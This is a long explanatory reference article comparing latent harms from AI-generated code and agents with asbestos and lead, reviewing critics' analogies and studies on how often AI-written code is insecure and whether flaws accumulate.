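# Latent harms from AI-generated code and deployed agents, compared with asbestos and lead

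## What a latent harm is, and why AI has been compared to asbestos

A latent harm is damage that appears long after the act or exposure that caused it. Asbestos and lead are the best-known cases. Industry put both into buildings, vehicles and pipes for decades, and much of the illness appeared only once the material was widespread and expensive to remove. Since 2019, several writers have compared artificial intelligence to such substances. The comparison has become stronger now that AI systems write a large share of new software and run as agents inside other people's computer systems, where a flaw left today may have no effect for months or years before causing a lot of damage.

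### Hazard, exposure, latency and stock

A hazard is anything that can cause harm, and exposure is the contact through which the harm happens. A sealed asbestos board in an attic is a hazard, but it exposes no one until someone drills into it. Latency is the time between exposure and visible damage. Software involves no physical exposure, so its latency starts when someone introduces the flaw. The stock is the amount of hazardous material, or the number of flaws, in place at a given time. Next year's stock is this year's stock, plus what people add, minus what they remove. If a country bans new asbestos, the additions stop, but the asbestos already in its buildings stays until someone removes it.

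Many harms from technology are not latent. Some are sudden accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and within hours people knew the cause and whom to blame. Others, such as road deaths, are ongoing, but people see them, count them every year and tolerate them.

Until damage appears, a latent harm looks the same as a small risk that never materialises. For example, a flaw may sit in a part of a program that no attacker can reach, and stay harmless until the owner retires the program. Telling the two apart takes hindsight, or data on how often similar flaws turned out to matter. Anyone who warns of a latent harm is therefore making a claim about how often such risks lead to damage, even if they give no number.

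### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of natural silicate minerals that resist fire and insulate well. Manufacturers used it in roofing shingles, floor and ceiling tiles, cement, pipe and boiler insulation, brake pads, ironing-board covers and some hairdryers, according to *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Exposure can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) and lung cancer. It can also cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the thin tissue that surrounds the lungs and lines the chest and abdomen. Most people with mesothelioma die within a year or two of diagnosis.

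Physicians recognised asbestosis as an occupational disease as early as 1900, and researchers had linked asbestos to mesothelioma by 1960, but American asbestos consumption kept rising until 1973. Estimates of how many people in the United States were exposed run from 27 million to 100 million, a range that shows how poor the records are. According to GAO, mesothelioma peaked at roughly 2,500 cases a year in the early 2000s, about thirty years after consumption peaked. That gap is only a rough measure of latency, since people were still exposed to asbestos in old buildings after 1973, but it fits the decades that usually pass between a worker's exposure and diagnosis. Some of the harm is also missing from the statistics, because American death certificates had no separate category for mesothelioma until 1999 and still do not distinguish lung cancers caused by asbestos from other lung cancers.

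### Lead

Lead is a soft, heavy metal. Three uses spread it through the twentieth-century environment. Paint makers used lead compounds as pigments. From the 1920s refiners added tetraethyl lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking, and exhaust carried the lead into the air and the soil beside roads. Water utilities and builders laid lead pipes because the metal bends easily and lasts. The United States ended most of these uses between the 1970s and the 1990s, but the old paint, contaminated soil and pipes remained in place.

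Lead damages the developing nervous system in young children and lowers their measured intelligence, and researchers have found no level of exposure that they regard as safe. In adults, it raises blood pressure and harms the kidneys. Bone stores lead for decades. At low doses, the damage is hard to see in any one person, because a child who has lost a few IQ points does not look ill and no test can show what that child would have scored without the exposure. Researchers detect the harm by comparing groups.

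With lead pipes, much of the delay comes before exposure, whereas with asbestos it comes after. An insulation worker breathes in fibres and falls ill decades later. A lead pipe can carry water for decades with little harm because a mineral crust forms on its inner surface. In 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, switched to a more corrosive water source without treating the water to protect the pipes. The crust broke down and lead reached the taps, even though the pipes were the same as the year before. Lead pipes are the closer comparison for software, where an old, unaltered flaw becomes dangerous because something around it changes.

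### Code, vulnerabilities and agents

Software consists of written instructions, called code, that computers carry out. AI-generated code is code that a language model wrote wholly or mainly, whether or not a person reviewed it. Teams record changes to their code in a shared history, and each recorded change is called a commit. A commit shows who submitted the change and when, but not necessarily whether a person or a language model wrote it.

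A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. For example, if a website inserts whatever a visitor types into a database command, a visitor who types part of a command instead of a name may be able to read or delete other people's records. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard list of types of weakness, in which this one is CWE-89. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) register gives a number to each individual vulnerability that someone has found and reported. CVE-2021-44228, for instance, is a flaw in Log4j, a free component used in many Java programs. Flaws in code that a company writes for its own use rarely enter the register, so CVE counts cover only some of the vulnerabilities that exist.

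An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using software tools, accounts and data. After a task ends, an agent may leave behind a changed file, a new account or a permission that nobody withdraws, whereas a chatbot that answers a question leaves only its answer.

Programmers call part of this problem technical debt, which *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2026) defines as the cost of future work needed to fix shortcuts taken during development. The most famous example is the two-digit year, which led to the Y2K crisis and cost hundreds of billions of dollars to fix worldwide. Y2K shows how much a trivial choice can cost once people have repeated it everywhere. But it makes latent harms look easier to prevent than they may be, because everyone knew when the flaw would cause failures, and owners had a reason to repair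 their own systems in time. Technical debt falls mainly on the code's owner, while a latent harm may fall on strangers, such as the people whose records are in the database.

### From Zittrain's remark to "forever chemicals"

The comparison with asbestos began in medicine. "I think of machine learning kind of as asbestos," the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain told a precision medicine conference in Boston, as reported in *Some experts are seriously wary of AI in healthcare* (Pearson). *What if healthcare AI is the next asbestos?* (Mathias, 2019) dates the talk to 18 June 2019. His reasons were that machine learning is all over the place although nobody explicitly installed it, that it has "possibly some latent bad effects that you might regret later", and that by then it is too hard to get out.

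Zittrain's example concerned the first half of that worry. According to KFF Health News' *Could Alexa Be Trained To Recognize Gasping Sounds*, he showed a picture of a cat that a Google algorithm had correctly labelled a tabby, then a nearly identical picture, with a few pixels changed, that the algorithm labelled guacamole with complete certainty. This is evidence of a hazard but not of a delayed one, since anyone looking at the screen could see the error at once. Zittrain made the asbestos comparison conditional in Harvard Gazette's *AI revolution in medicine* (2020), saying that AI in health care could resemble asbestos if people did it wrong.

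The asbestos comparison for code comes from the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow and predates the present wave of AI. In *Machine learning's crumbling foundations* (2021), published in his newsletter Pluralistic, he wrote about insecure software in general, with human programmers in mind. He pointed out that even careful programmers build on insecure libraries and connect their work to insecure databases, and he compared the result to asbestos crumbling in the walls and drifting into the air.

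He has since applied the image to several things. In Pluralistic's *AI can't do your job* (2025), the asbestos was automated decision-making in the US government, where chatbots were to replace federal workers. In September 2025 he used it for AI in society at large, and Futurism's *Cory Doctorow Says the AI Industry Is About to Collapse* quoted his line about descendants digging it out. In a lecture published that December, Pluralistic's *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*, he tied the image to an investment bubble: firms dismiss skilled staff, most AI companies then fail, and nobody is left who can do the work. These claims are about lost skills and bad decisions, so evidence about flawed code would neither confirm nor refute them.

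The lecture describes one concrete mechanism for harm from AI-generated code. A language model writing a program may include a library (a ready-made component) that has a plausible name but does not exist. Attackers who can predict the name publish a malicious library under it, and the program then pulls in their code.

Doctorow's fullest statement about software is *Code is a liability (not an asset)*, published on Pluralistic on 6 January 2026. He distinguishes writing code, or making something that runs well, from software engineering, or making something that fails well and that other people can later understand and adapt. He argues that code wears out because the world around it changes. For example, older Unix systems that count time in 32-bit seconds will run out of numbers in 2038 even if nobody has touched them. If AI produces code far faster than anyone can engineer it, he argues,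 it will create repair work on a massive scale, and he predicts generations of employment in "digital asbestos removal".

Doctorow's premise that AI can write code but cannot do software engineering is out of date. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His arithmetic about agents is also wrong. He reasons that if each of a couple of dozen AI processes is 95% reliable, the chance that all of them succeed "rounds to zero". For 24 independent processes, the chance is about 29% (0.95 to the power of 24), which is still poor, and checking between steps would raise it. He also does not measure how often AI-written code is faulty, and his figure of 10,000 times a programmer's output is rhetoric.

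A narrower claim remains, and it does not depend on the models being weak. Doctorow accepts that AI is useful for one-off scripts and for routine code that an experienced engineer has time to check. The problem arises when code that nobody could have reviewed goes into systems that many other systems rely on. How often such code is insecure is an empirical question.

The most careful version of the comparison replaces asbestos with PFAS, industrial compounds known as forever chemicals because they barely break down. Miranda Bogen, chief technologist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, made it in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, published in 2026 in the newsletter *Elicitation* (her authorship is confirmed by Reletter's directory entry, *Elicitation*). Others have drawn the same parallel, including the Center for Humane Technology's *Forever Chemicals, Forever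 Consequences*, a podcast episode with Rob Bilott, a lawyer who has fought chemical companies over PFAS for nearly three decades.

Bogen cites Zittrain and adds the history of what companies knew. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont realised that low doses seemed to enlarge the livers of rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. She expects some AI harms to accumulate in the same way, at low doses, in people nobody will be able to identify individually. Her example is a hiring system that never rejects anyone outright but keeps ranking certain candidates a little lower.

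She takes her method from a 1983 report by the US National Research Council, which divided risk assessment into four stages. Hazard identification establishes whether a substance can cause harm at all, dose-response assessment measures how the harm varies with the dose, and exposure assessment estimates who is exposed and to how much. Risk characterization combines the results. Deciding what to do about the risk was to be a separate job, so that policy preferences would not influence the science. The dose-response stage applies poorly to code, because the danger from asbestos rises with the amount inhaled, whereas one vulnerability in the right place can be enough for an attacker. Bogen's picture of low-dose harm fits her hiring system better than it fits a database.

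She acknowledges that the analogy fails in some ways. The set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation is stable, while new AI models keep appearing and a small adjustment can change how safe one is. Limits on systems that produce text and images also raise questions of free expression that limits on industrial chemicals do not, though this concern applies more to chatbots than to code inside a payment system. Her list omits another difference that applies to software. Asbestos acts on whoever breathes it, but many software flaws do damage only if an attacker finds them, so how long the harm stays latent depends partly on how hard people look for the flaws.

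### The comparison as an argument

Zittrain, Doctorow and Bogen each offer an image and some reasons. None of them lays the comparison out premise by premise. The following reconstruction is this reference's own, and it has seven conditions:

1. Hazard: the material can do serious harm.
2. Build-up: people add it faster than they remove it.
3. Delay: the harm comes long after the exposure, or after someone introduced the flaw.
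4. Neglected warnings: early evidence exists, and those who could act on it do not. With asbestos, 73 years separate the recognition of asbestosis from the peak of American use.
5. Lost traces: by the time damage appears, it is hard to show whose product caused it.
6. Insolvent payers: those responsible can no longer pay. About 100 companies had gone bankrupt at least partly over asbestos by 2011, according to GAO, and trust funds took over many of their debts to victims.
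7. Costly removal: taking the material out costs far more than keeping it out would have.

The conclusion is that institutions to limit, trace, insure, compensate and clean up should exist before the harm appears.

Zittrain already mentions delay and costly removal. Doctorow adds the build-up. He also predicts that most AI companies will fail, which is a version of the insolvent-payer problem, though he does not connect it to compensation. Bogen adds suppressed warnings and untraceable victims.

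The argument can still support a weaker conclusion if some of the conditions fail. If there is no hazard, the other conditions don't matter. If harm is quick, most of the case for special institutions also fails, because ordinary feedback operates: customers leave, insurers raise their prices, and courts hear claims while the records and the defendants still exist. If harm is late but traceable, and the responsible firms are solvent, longer time limits for lawsuits may be enough.

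Victims may be unable to show who caused the harm, or the company responsible may be unable to pay. These problems need different remedies, and one can occur without much of the other, as happened with lead. Several large American makers of lead pigment stayed in business, but most suits against them failed, often because no plaintiff could show whose pigment was on the wall. A record of who supplied what would have helped those plaintiffs a great deal, while a compulsory insurance fund would have done little for them. Such a fund is the more useful remedy when good records identify the supplier but the supplier has no money left.

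The fourth condition is unusual because the comparison is itself a warning. If software companies and regulators act on it, the condition no longer holds, and they will already be doing part of what the conclusion recommends.

Preventing every flaw can cost more than removing only the ones that matter, even if removing a flaw costs ten times as much as preventing it. Suppose that preventing a flaw costs $1 and removing it later costs $10, but only one flaw in twenty ever needs removing. Preventing all twenty costs $20, while waiting and removing the one costs $10. Preventing them all is justified only if enough of them would need removing, or if they would do enough damage before removal to make up the difference.

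## How often AI-written code is insecure

AI-generated code meets the first condition, hazard, because it sometimes contains flaws that can do serious harm. Language models still write one of the most damaging flaws in software, which can fit in three lines of code. It is harder to say how often they do so, and whether they do so more often than people.

### SQL injection in three lines

SQL injection is the common name for CWE-89, the flaw that lets a visitor type part of a database command. This Python code, which looks up a patient by name, contains it:

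```python
name = request.args["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The first line takes whatever the visitor typed. The second pastes it between two quotation marks in a command written in SQL, the usual language for databases. The third sends the command to the database. If the visitor types `Ada`, the database looks for patients named Ada. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the name early and the command becomes:

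```sql
SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every patient. The safe version is no longer:

```python
name = request.args["name"]
query = "SELECT * FROM patients WHERE name = ?"
db.execute(query, (name,))
```

The question mark is a placeholder, and the third line now sends the name separately from the command. The database treats the name as plain text whatever it contains, so it responds to the attack by only searching for a patient whose name matches that text.

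For Ada, both versions return the same records, so a programmer who checks only that the program works will not notice the difference. Veracode, which sells code-scanning tools, gives this as one reason models write insecure code (*Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update*, 2026). AI developers train models largely on whether code works, and the public code models learn from is full of queries built the unsafe way.

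### Tests on set tasks

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce et al., 2022) tested GitHub Copilot, one of the first AI coding assistants, on 89 programming tasks in which a well-known weakness was possible. About 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot produced were vulnerable. The model tested is now several generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest. Later tests have kept the basic design, in which researchers choose tasks that a programmer could complete safely or unsafely and count the unsafe answers.

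Veracode has run a test of this kind repeatedly since 2025, and by July 2026 it had covered more than 100 models. The test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. In each task, the model must complete a function from a comment that describes what it should do but does not mention security. Veracode's own static analysis tool grades the answers.

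In July 2025, Veracode (2025) reported flaws in 45% of cases, a pass rate of 55%. The average pass rate was 56% a year later, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), and 62% in Veracode's 29 October release (2026). The table shows pass rates by type of flaw. The October breakdown comes from *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), a programmer's blog post that checks Veracode's arithmetic.

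| Pass rate | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Average of the four rows above | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Veracode's headline average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

Cross-site scripting happens when a website displays one visitor's text without neutralising it, so that another visitor's browser runs it as a program. Log injection happens when unfiltered input reaches a program's log, letting an attacker forge entries. Veracode attributes the split to models being good at recognising patterns, such as the placeholder above, but poor at following input through several functions to where it does damage. Vonk adds that cross-site scripting often has a standard fix too, which newer models are more likely to use, while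 log injection has none.

The average pass rate depends heavily on which flaws Veracode picked, so "nearly half of AI code is insecure" is a poor summary of these results. Models avoided SQL injection and cryptography flaws more than 80% of the time, but introduced the other two of the four types tested more than 80% of the time. A test of only the first two would have produced a pass rate of about 85%, and a test of only the other two about 15%.

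The headline figures also do not match the breakdown. If each type of flaw has the same number of tasks, the overall average should equal the average of the four rows. The reported overall average was six points higher in the spring and almost twelve points higher in October. Vonk, who noticed the October gap, found that 62% matches the average of the 18 models on the leaderboard, and that Veracode does not explain the difference. The rows may include older models. Whatever the reason, the rise from 56% to 62% is weak evidence that models in general have improved, because the average of the rows rose by only about one point and Veracode compared 18 models in October with a different set of 11 in July.

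Scores for one company's models over time are more informative. In October 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 49% of tasks, according to Veracode. A year later its successor Claude Opus 5.5 passed 73% and tied for first place with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol. Most of that large improvement was catching up, since OpenAI's GPT-5 models had already scored 70–72% a year earlier, according to Veracode's spring update. The best score has therefore barely risen in a year, although Veracode's October 2026 release calls 73% a record and gives the previous high as 68%. Even the top-scoring models still produced flawed code in more than a quarter of the tasks.

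Specialised training has not helped much. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) puts models built for coding at 51% and general-purpose models at 52%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, averaged 56%, and the others averaged 51%. These results are for models on their own, without agent software, added safeguards or human review.

### Working code, secure code and security instructions

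A study by Ilya Kabanov tested models in a way that is closer to how developers now use them. Checkmarx, which also sells code-security products, paid for the study and says it neither designed the tests nor influenced the conclusions. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, Kabanov gave 200 tasks to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some tasks came from CyberSecEval, a benchmark that asks for short snippets of code. The others came from SusVibes, a benchmark in which the model works in a real open-source project on a task based on a vulnerability the project once had.

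The study scored whether code worked and whether it was secure separately. The models produced working solutions for 83–95% of tasks, up from 44–61% for an earlier generation. Only 24–36% of solutions both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to expose. In one test, the model that most often wrote correct code ranked last for security.

Kabanov also tried to close the gap. Telling the model to follow good security practice added only 1 to 8 percentage points on the SusVibes tasks. Asking it to reason harder did not make the code more secure and halved the number of working solutions. Having the model first write a threat model (an account of how someone might attack the program) helped more, with 43–49% of solutions both working and secure. Adding a separate security review afterwards raised that to 47–56%, but took four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone.

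In several cases the model's plan included exactly the right defence, but the code left it out. At least some of these failures therefore occurred in carrying out the plan, and a better process can prevent them. That makes the hazard more manageable than that of asbestos, which is a fixed property of the mineral, provided that someone pays for the extra steps. The study predates Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, which may do better, but a plain instruction had only a small effect in the study, so relying on a sentence in a prompt is risky.

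### Code in public repositories

Field studies examine code that people have published. In February 2024, Schreiber and Tippe (2025, *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*) searched GitHub for phrases such as "using ChatGPT". Filtering left 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. They dropped 586 in which the phrase was not in a comment and examined the other 7,117 with CodeQL, a static analysis tool. They found no weakness from the CWE list in 87.9% of these files, and 4,241 instances of such weaknesses in the other 861.

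The rates varied more by language than by AI tool. CodeQL flagged 16–19% of the Python files from ChatGPT and Copilot, about 9% of their JavaScript files and 3–7% of their TypeScript files. The 77 types of weakness found in this published code included SQL injection, the three-line flaw described earlier, which had the highest average severity in the sample (8.76 out of 10).

The 12% of files with a weakness could be too high or too low. Schreiber and Tippe counted everything below the comment as AI-generated, and the first flaw typically came 43 lines further down, so people may have written some of the flawed code. Some CWE entries, such as a failure to close a file after use, are often only bugs. Static analysis also misses flaws in a program's logic, which would make the figure too low. The sample is unusual because more than 90% of it came from ChatGPT, all of it is at least two and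 a half years old, and people who label their code as AI-written may more often be students or beginners than professionals.

For *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), from Peking University and Tencent, built a detector for AI-written code so that they didn't need labels. They applied it to changes in the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects from 2022 to mid-2025, and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to entries in the CVE register. The flaws they attributed to AI were about as severe as the human ones, with a median score of 7.0 out of 10 against 7.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. But an attacker could reach 86.8% of the AI flaws over a network, compared with 80.8% of the human ones.

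The detector behind these results is not accurate enough to support them. In a test on equal numbers of AI-written and human-written files, it classified 71.8% correctly. The published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the human files. At that rate, it would attribute about 29% of a project to AI even if people wrote all of it. The study's figures for Java (25%) and C (27%) are lower than that, so they are compatible with no AI-generated code.

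The results for 2022 are even stranger. Wang and colleagues put AI's contribution at 60–68% throughout that year, although Copilot became generally available only in June and ChatGPT appeared at the end of November. Correcting for the known error rates raises the estimate to 72–90%. More likely, the detector mistakes much recent human code for AI output. Its test could not have revealed this, because the human files dated from 2008 to 2010.

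The paper is also inconsistent about where AI-generated code is used. According to the abstract, it is concentrated in tests, documentation and other routine material, while core logic stays mostly human-written. But in the body, the AI share is 34% for core logic and only 22% for tests. The paper also reports in one place that AI introduces more vulnerabilities than it fixes in every language, and in another that AI consistently fixed them at a higher rate than it introduced them in 2022.

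If the detector mixes up the two groups, their flaws will look similar even if they differ, so the similar severity scores are weak evidence that the flaws are equally severe. The gap in network exposure may be real, but the kind of application could explain it. The detector found the highest AI shares in TypeScript and C#, which developers often use for web applications, and flaws in web applications are reachable over a network whether AI or a person wrote the code.

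### Why laboratory and field rates differ

The failure rate near 45% in Veracode's tests and the 12% rate in Schreiber and Tippe's files could both be true of the same model. Veracode's rate is a share of tasks in which the model could make a dangerous mistake, while Schreiber and Tippe's is a share of all files, many of which never touch a password, a database or a stranger's input. If 27% of files gave the model one chance to make such a mistake, and it did so 45% of the time, about 12% of files would be flawed. The 27% is hypothetical, since nobody has measured the real share.

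Other differences probably also make Schreiber and Tippe's rate lower than Veracode's. A person may have corrected published code before committing it, whereas Veracode grades the model's first answer. Schreiber and Tippe also collected single files, which makes it hard to spot flaws that appear only when data passes from one file to another, the kind that models are worst at avoiding.

The laboratory rate is more useful to someone about to ask a model for a login page. The field rate is the better starting point for estimating how many flaws are in place across an economy, though it would need newer and more representative data.

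### The missing human baseline

The first condition is only that the material can do serious harm, so it holds even if people write worse code than models. A human baseline matters for judging whether limiting AI-generated code would help. Builders could replace asbestos with other insulation, and the usual replacement for AI-generated code is human-written code. If people make the same mistakes equally often, a limit on AI-generated code would not make each program any safer.

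Veracode's published averages compare models with one another, not with programmers, and Schreiber and Tippe had no control group. They recommend an experiment in which people and AI systems complete identical tasks. Wang and colleagues do compare AI flaws with human ones, but their data can't reliably show which code is safer. They attribute less than 25% of the vulnerabilities in their sample to AI and estimate that AI wrote more than half of the code, which would make AI code much safer than human code. However, their detector would mistakenly flag a larger share of purely human code than the share of vulnerabilities they attribute to AI.

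An older study, *Is GitHub's Copilot as bad as humans at introducing vulnerabilities in code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan, 2023), compared Copilot with human programmers more directly. The researchers went back to points in real C and C++ projects where a programmer had introduced a vulnerability, and had Copilot write the code instead. Copilot repeated the vulnerable code about 33% of the time and produced the later, corrected version about 25% of the time. The comparison favours Copilot because the researchers chose only tasks that the human programmers had failed. SusVibes has the same bias. A model that fails most of its tasks may still be doing better than the people who first wrote that code, and the result is weak evidence about ordinary work, where programmers often get things right.

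It is therefore unclear whether current models write less secure code than people do. The models make familiar mistakes, some of them very often. Even a model that made fewer mistakes per line than people could increase the total number of flaws if it wrote enough code. For example, half as many flaws per line in three times as much code would mean 50% more flaws.

### Whether developers trust the code too much

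An insecure suggestion does no harm if a developer catches it. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry and colleagues gave 47 people security-related tasks, such as encrypting a message. According to Schreiber and Tippe's summary, participants who used OpenAI's Codex model introduced more vulnerabilities than the control group and were more confident in their solutions. Within the assisted group, people who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts tended to write safer code.

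A second experiment was more reassuring. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues asked 58 students to write a shopping list program in C, and those with an AI assistant made critical security errors at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. Schreiber and Tippe cite the study as finding better security among programmers with AI help, which is a stronger claim than the study's own conclusion. Both experiments are small and they used different tasks, so they do not establish a general tendency to over-trust AI assistants. Perry and colleagues' result is more worrying for code that handles secrets, because their tasks tested security knowledge directly.

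In both experiments, people worked with an assistant that offered suggestions as they wrote. A developer who uses an agent may instead receive a finished change with an explanation of how it works. Kabanov's results suggest that a developer who reads only the plan could have good reason to trust the code and still be wrong, because the plan may name the right defence when the code leaves it out.

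## Whether insecure code builds up and spreads

A flaw that a developer misses adds to those already in place. The second condition (build-up) requires the total to rise, which depends on how much new code people write, how often it is insecure, and how quickly they remove flaws.

### A model of the stock

A short formula describes how the stock changes from one period to the next:

S(t+1) = S(t)(1 − r) + aV

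S(t) is the number of flaws at the start of period t, and V is the amount of new code per period. The letter a stands for the number of flaws per unit of new code, and r for the share of existing flaws that people remove each period by repairing or retiring the code. The stock of flaws grows as long as additions, aV, exceed removals, rS(t). If a, V and r stay constant, the stock settles at aV/r.

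As an illustration, suppose the programmers in some country write 100 million lines of code a year with 10 security flaws per million lines, and remove a quarter of all existing flaws each year. The total settles at 4,000 flaws, where the 1,000 added each year match the 1,000 removed. AI tools then raise output to 250 million lines a year and cut the flaw rate to 6 per million. New code now has 40% fewer flaws per line, but there is so much more of it that programmers add 1,500 flaws a year instead of 1,000. The total reaches 4,500 after one year and about 5,500 after five, and eventually levels off at 6,000. To hold it at 4,000, people would have to remove 37.5% of existing flaws each year instead of 25%.

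The example assumes that output jumps once and then stays level. If output instead keeps growing by a fixed percentage each year, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, unless a falls or r rises. The example also assumes that people remove a fixed share of the flaws, so a larger stock leads to more repairs. If they have time for only 1,000 repairs a year, the stock grows by 500 flaws a year without limit. AI tools that find and repair flaws could keep the stock smaller by raising r. The model alone therefore doesn't show whether flaws will build up.

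### Evidence from 302,600 AI-labelled commits

The most direct measurements come from Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They searched GitHub for commits that carry an explicit sign of an AI tool, such as a bot's account name or a line crediting Claude as co-author. They found 302,600 commits by five assistants (GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini and Devin) in 6,299 projects. They ran static analysis on the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files in each commit, before and after the change. They counted a problem as introduced if it appeared only afterwards, on a changed line, and as fixed if it disappeared.

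The commits introduced 484,366 issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, meaning code that may work but is harder to maintain, such as an unused variable or an error handler that silently ignores every error. Another 6.0% were correctness issues, such as using an undefined variable. The remaining 4.7%, or 22,687, were security issues. The tools flagged no new issues in more than 90% of the commits, and only 1.7% introduced a security issue. The rate can be much higher in sensitive code. Semgrep, one of the scanners Liu and colleagues used, flagged new issues in 15.4% of the 675 security-related AI-generated pull requests (proposed changes) in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026).

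According to Liu and colleagues, AI-labelled commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but introduced about 1.5 security issues for each one they fixed. This ratio leaves out fixes people made in other commits, so it does not show whether the total number of security issues in these projects rose.

Liu and colleagues therefore also checked which of the introduced issues were still in the latest version of each project. Overall, 22.7% were.

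| Time since introduction | Issues tracked | Still present | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |

If r were constant, the share of issues remaining would fall steadily with age. At the three-month removal rate implied by the top row, only about 1% would remain after nine months, but 22.8% did. The data fit better if people remove most issues quickly and leave a minority in place almost indefinitely. For example, Copilot added a possible SQL injection to a Microsoft project, and the maintainer removed it after several weeks. In December 2024, Devin added a web request with no time limit to another project, which can leave a program waiting forever. The request was still there when Liu and colleagues checked. If this pattern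 is general, the long-run stock depends mainly on the flaws that survive the first few weeks.

The pattern is uncertain because each age group contains different projects and tools. The search also covered all branches, including drafts that a project may never have adopted. An issue in an abandoned draft would look like one that somebody had removed, so the share surviving in adopted code could be higher than 22.7%.

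The number of surviving issues rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. Much of that rise was inevitable, because AI-labelled commits were rare before 2025 and more than half of the tracked issues were under three months old. The rise shows that unfixed issues have accumulated, but it does not show at what number they will level off.

The survival figures are also weak evidence about vulnerabilities, because they cover all issues, most of which are code smells. In a manual check of 99 issues, 85.9% were real, but a random sample of that size would contain only about five security issues, so the share of real ones among security issues could be quite different. The security category also includes patterns that attackers can't use yet but that a later change could make dangerous. These are closer to a latent harm than an open vulnerability is, though some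 will never matter. Liu and colleagues covered only commits with an AI label in public projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), and had no human comparison group.

### Whether people clean up AI code faster than their own

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) provide part of the missing comparison in *Will It Survive?*. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 accepted pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025, and compared agents' lines with human lines in the same projects. When each pull request counted equally, agents' lines were about 17% less likely than human lines to change at any given moment. When each line counted equally, the difference was not statistically significant.

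In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, the same researchers (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) later ran 88 versions of the analysis to test how far such results depend on method. In nearly all of them, code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as human code. For Devin, which works more independently, the result changed with the statistical method. An earlier study by Xia and Miller had found more bug-fixing changes to agent code than to human code, but on the new data that result depended on how the researchers classified the purpose of each change.

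A line may go unchanged because it is good or because it is neglected, and most changes have nothing to do with security. Still, these results give no sign that projects clean up AI-generated code faster than human-written code. If r is about the same for both, any extra build-up has to come from aV. The build-up condition therefore looks plausible for security flaws in public projects that use AI heavily, but nobody has shown it for software as a whole. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a study plan on this question, calls the accumulation of such problems across releases an open research challenge.

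### How a flaw can spread

The stock model counts flaws but doesn't account for whether they are related. If a thousand programs contain the same mistake, an attacker who learns to exploit it in one can exploit it in many others. The same mistake can spread to many programs by several routes, and researchers have measured some of these better than others.

Copying is the oldest way insecure code spreads. The company GitClear found an eightfold increase in duplicated blocks of code between 2020 and 2024, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared likely AI code with similar human code and found that projects reused the AI code less across files. A flaw in a function that ten files share can be fixed once, but if each file has its own copy, all ten copies need fixing. Any estimate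 of how many flaws this duplication has multiplied is conjecture.

Flaws in shared dependencies, the components that many programs load, spread without anyone copying them. Log4j is the standard example. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes and found that when agents added or updated a component, they chose a version with already published vulnerabilities 2.46% of the time, more often than people did. This route is the easiest to block, because a tool can check each version against a public list of known vulnerabilities before installation.

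A language model can also repeat the same flaws in projects that share no code. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) had six models write web applications and measured how consistently a feature, such as a login form, came with the same flaw. Consistency ranged from 31% to 51% across the models. When the researchers reworded the request, 12–36% of the pattern persisted. For every model, flaws carried over between different kinds of application (42–59%) more than they recurred within one kind (28–46%), which suggests that the models have general coding habits. Different models may also share some of these habits. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) found that three models given identical requests produced the same types of vulnerability in the same places.

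Laboratory studies have measured this route using scanner findings, not all of which an attacker could exploit. Evidence from real projects is weaker. Wang and colleagues report near-identical insecure templates in unrelated projects, but they used their inaccurate detector to identify AI-generated code.

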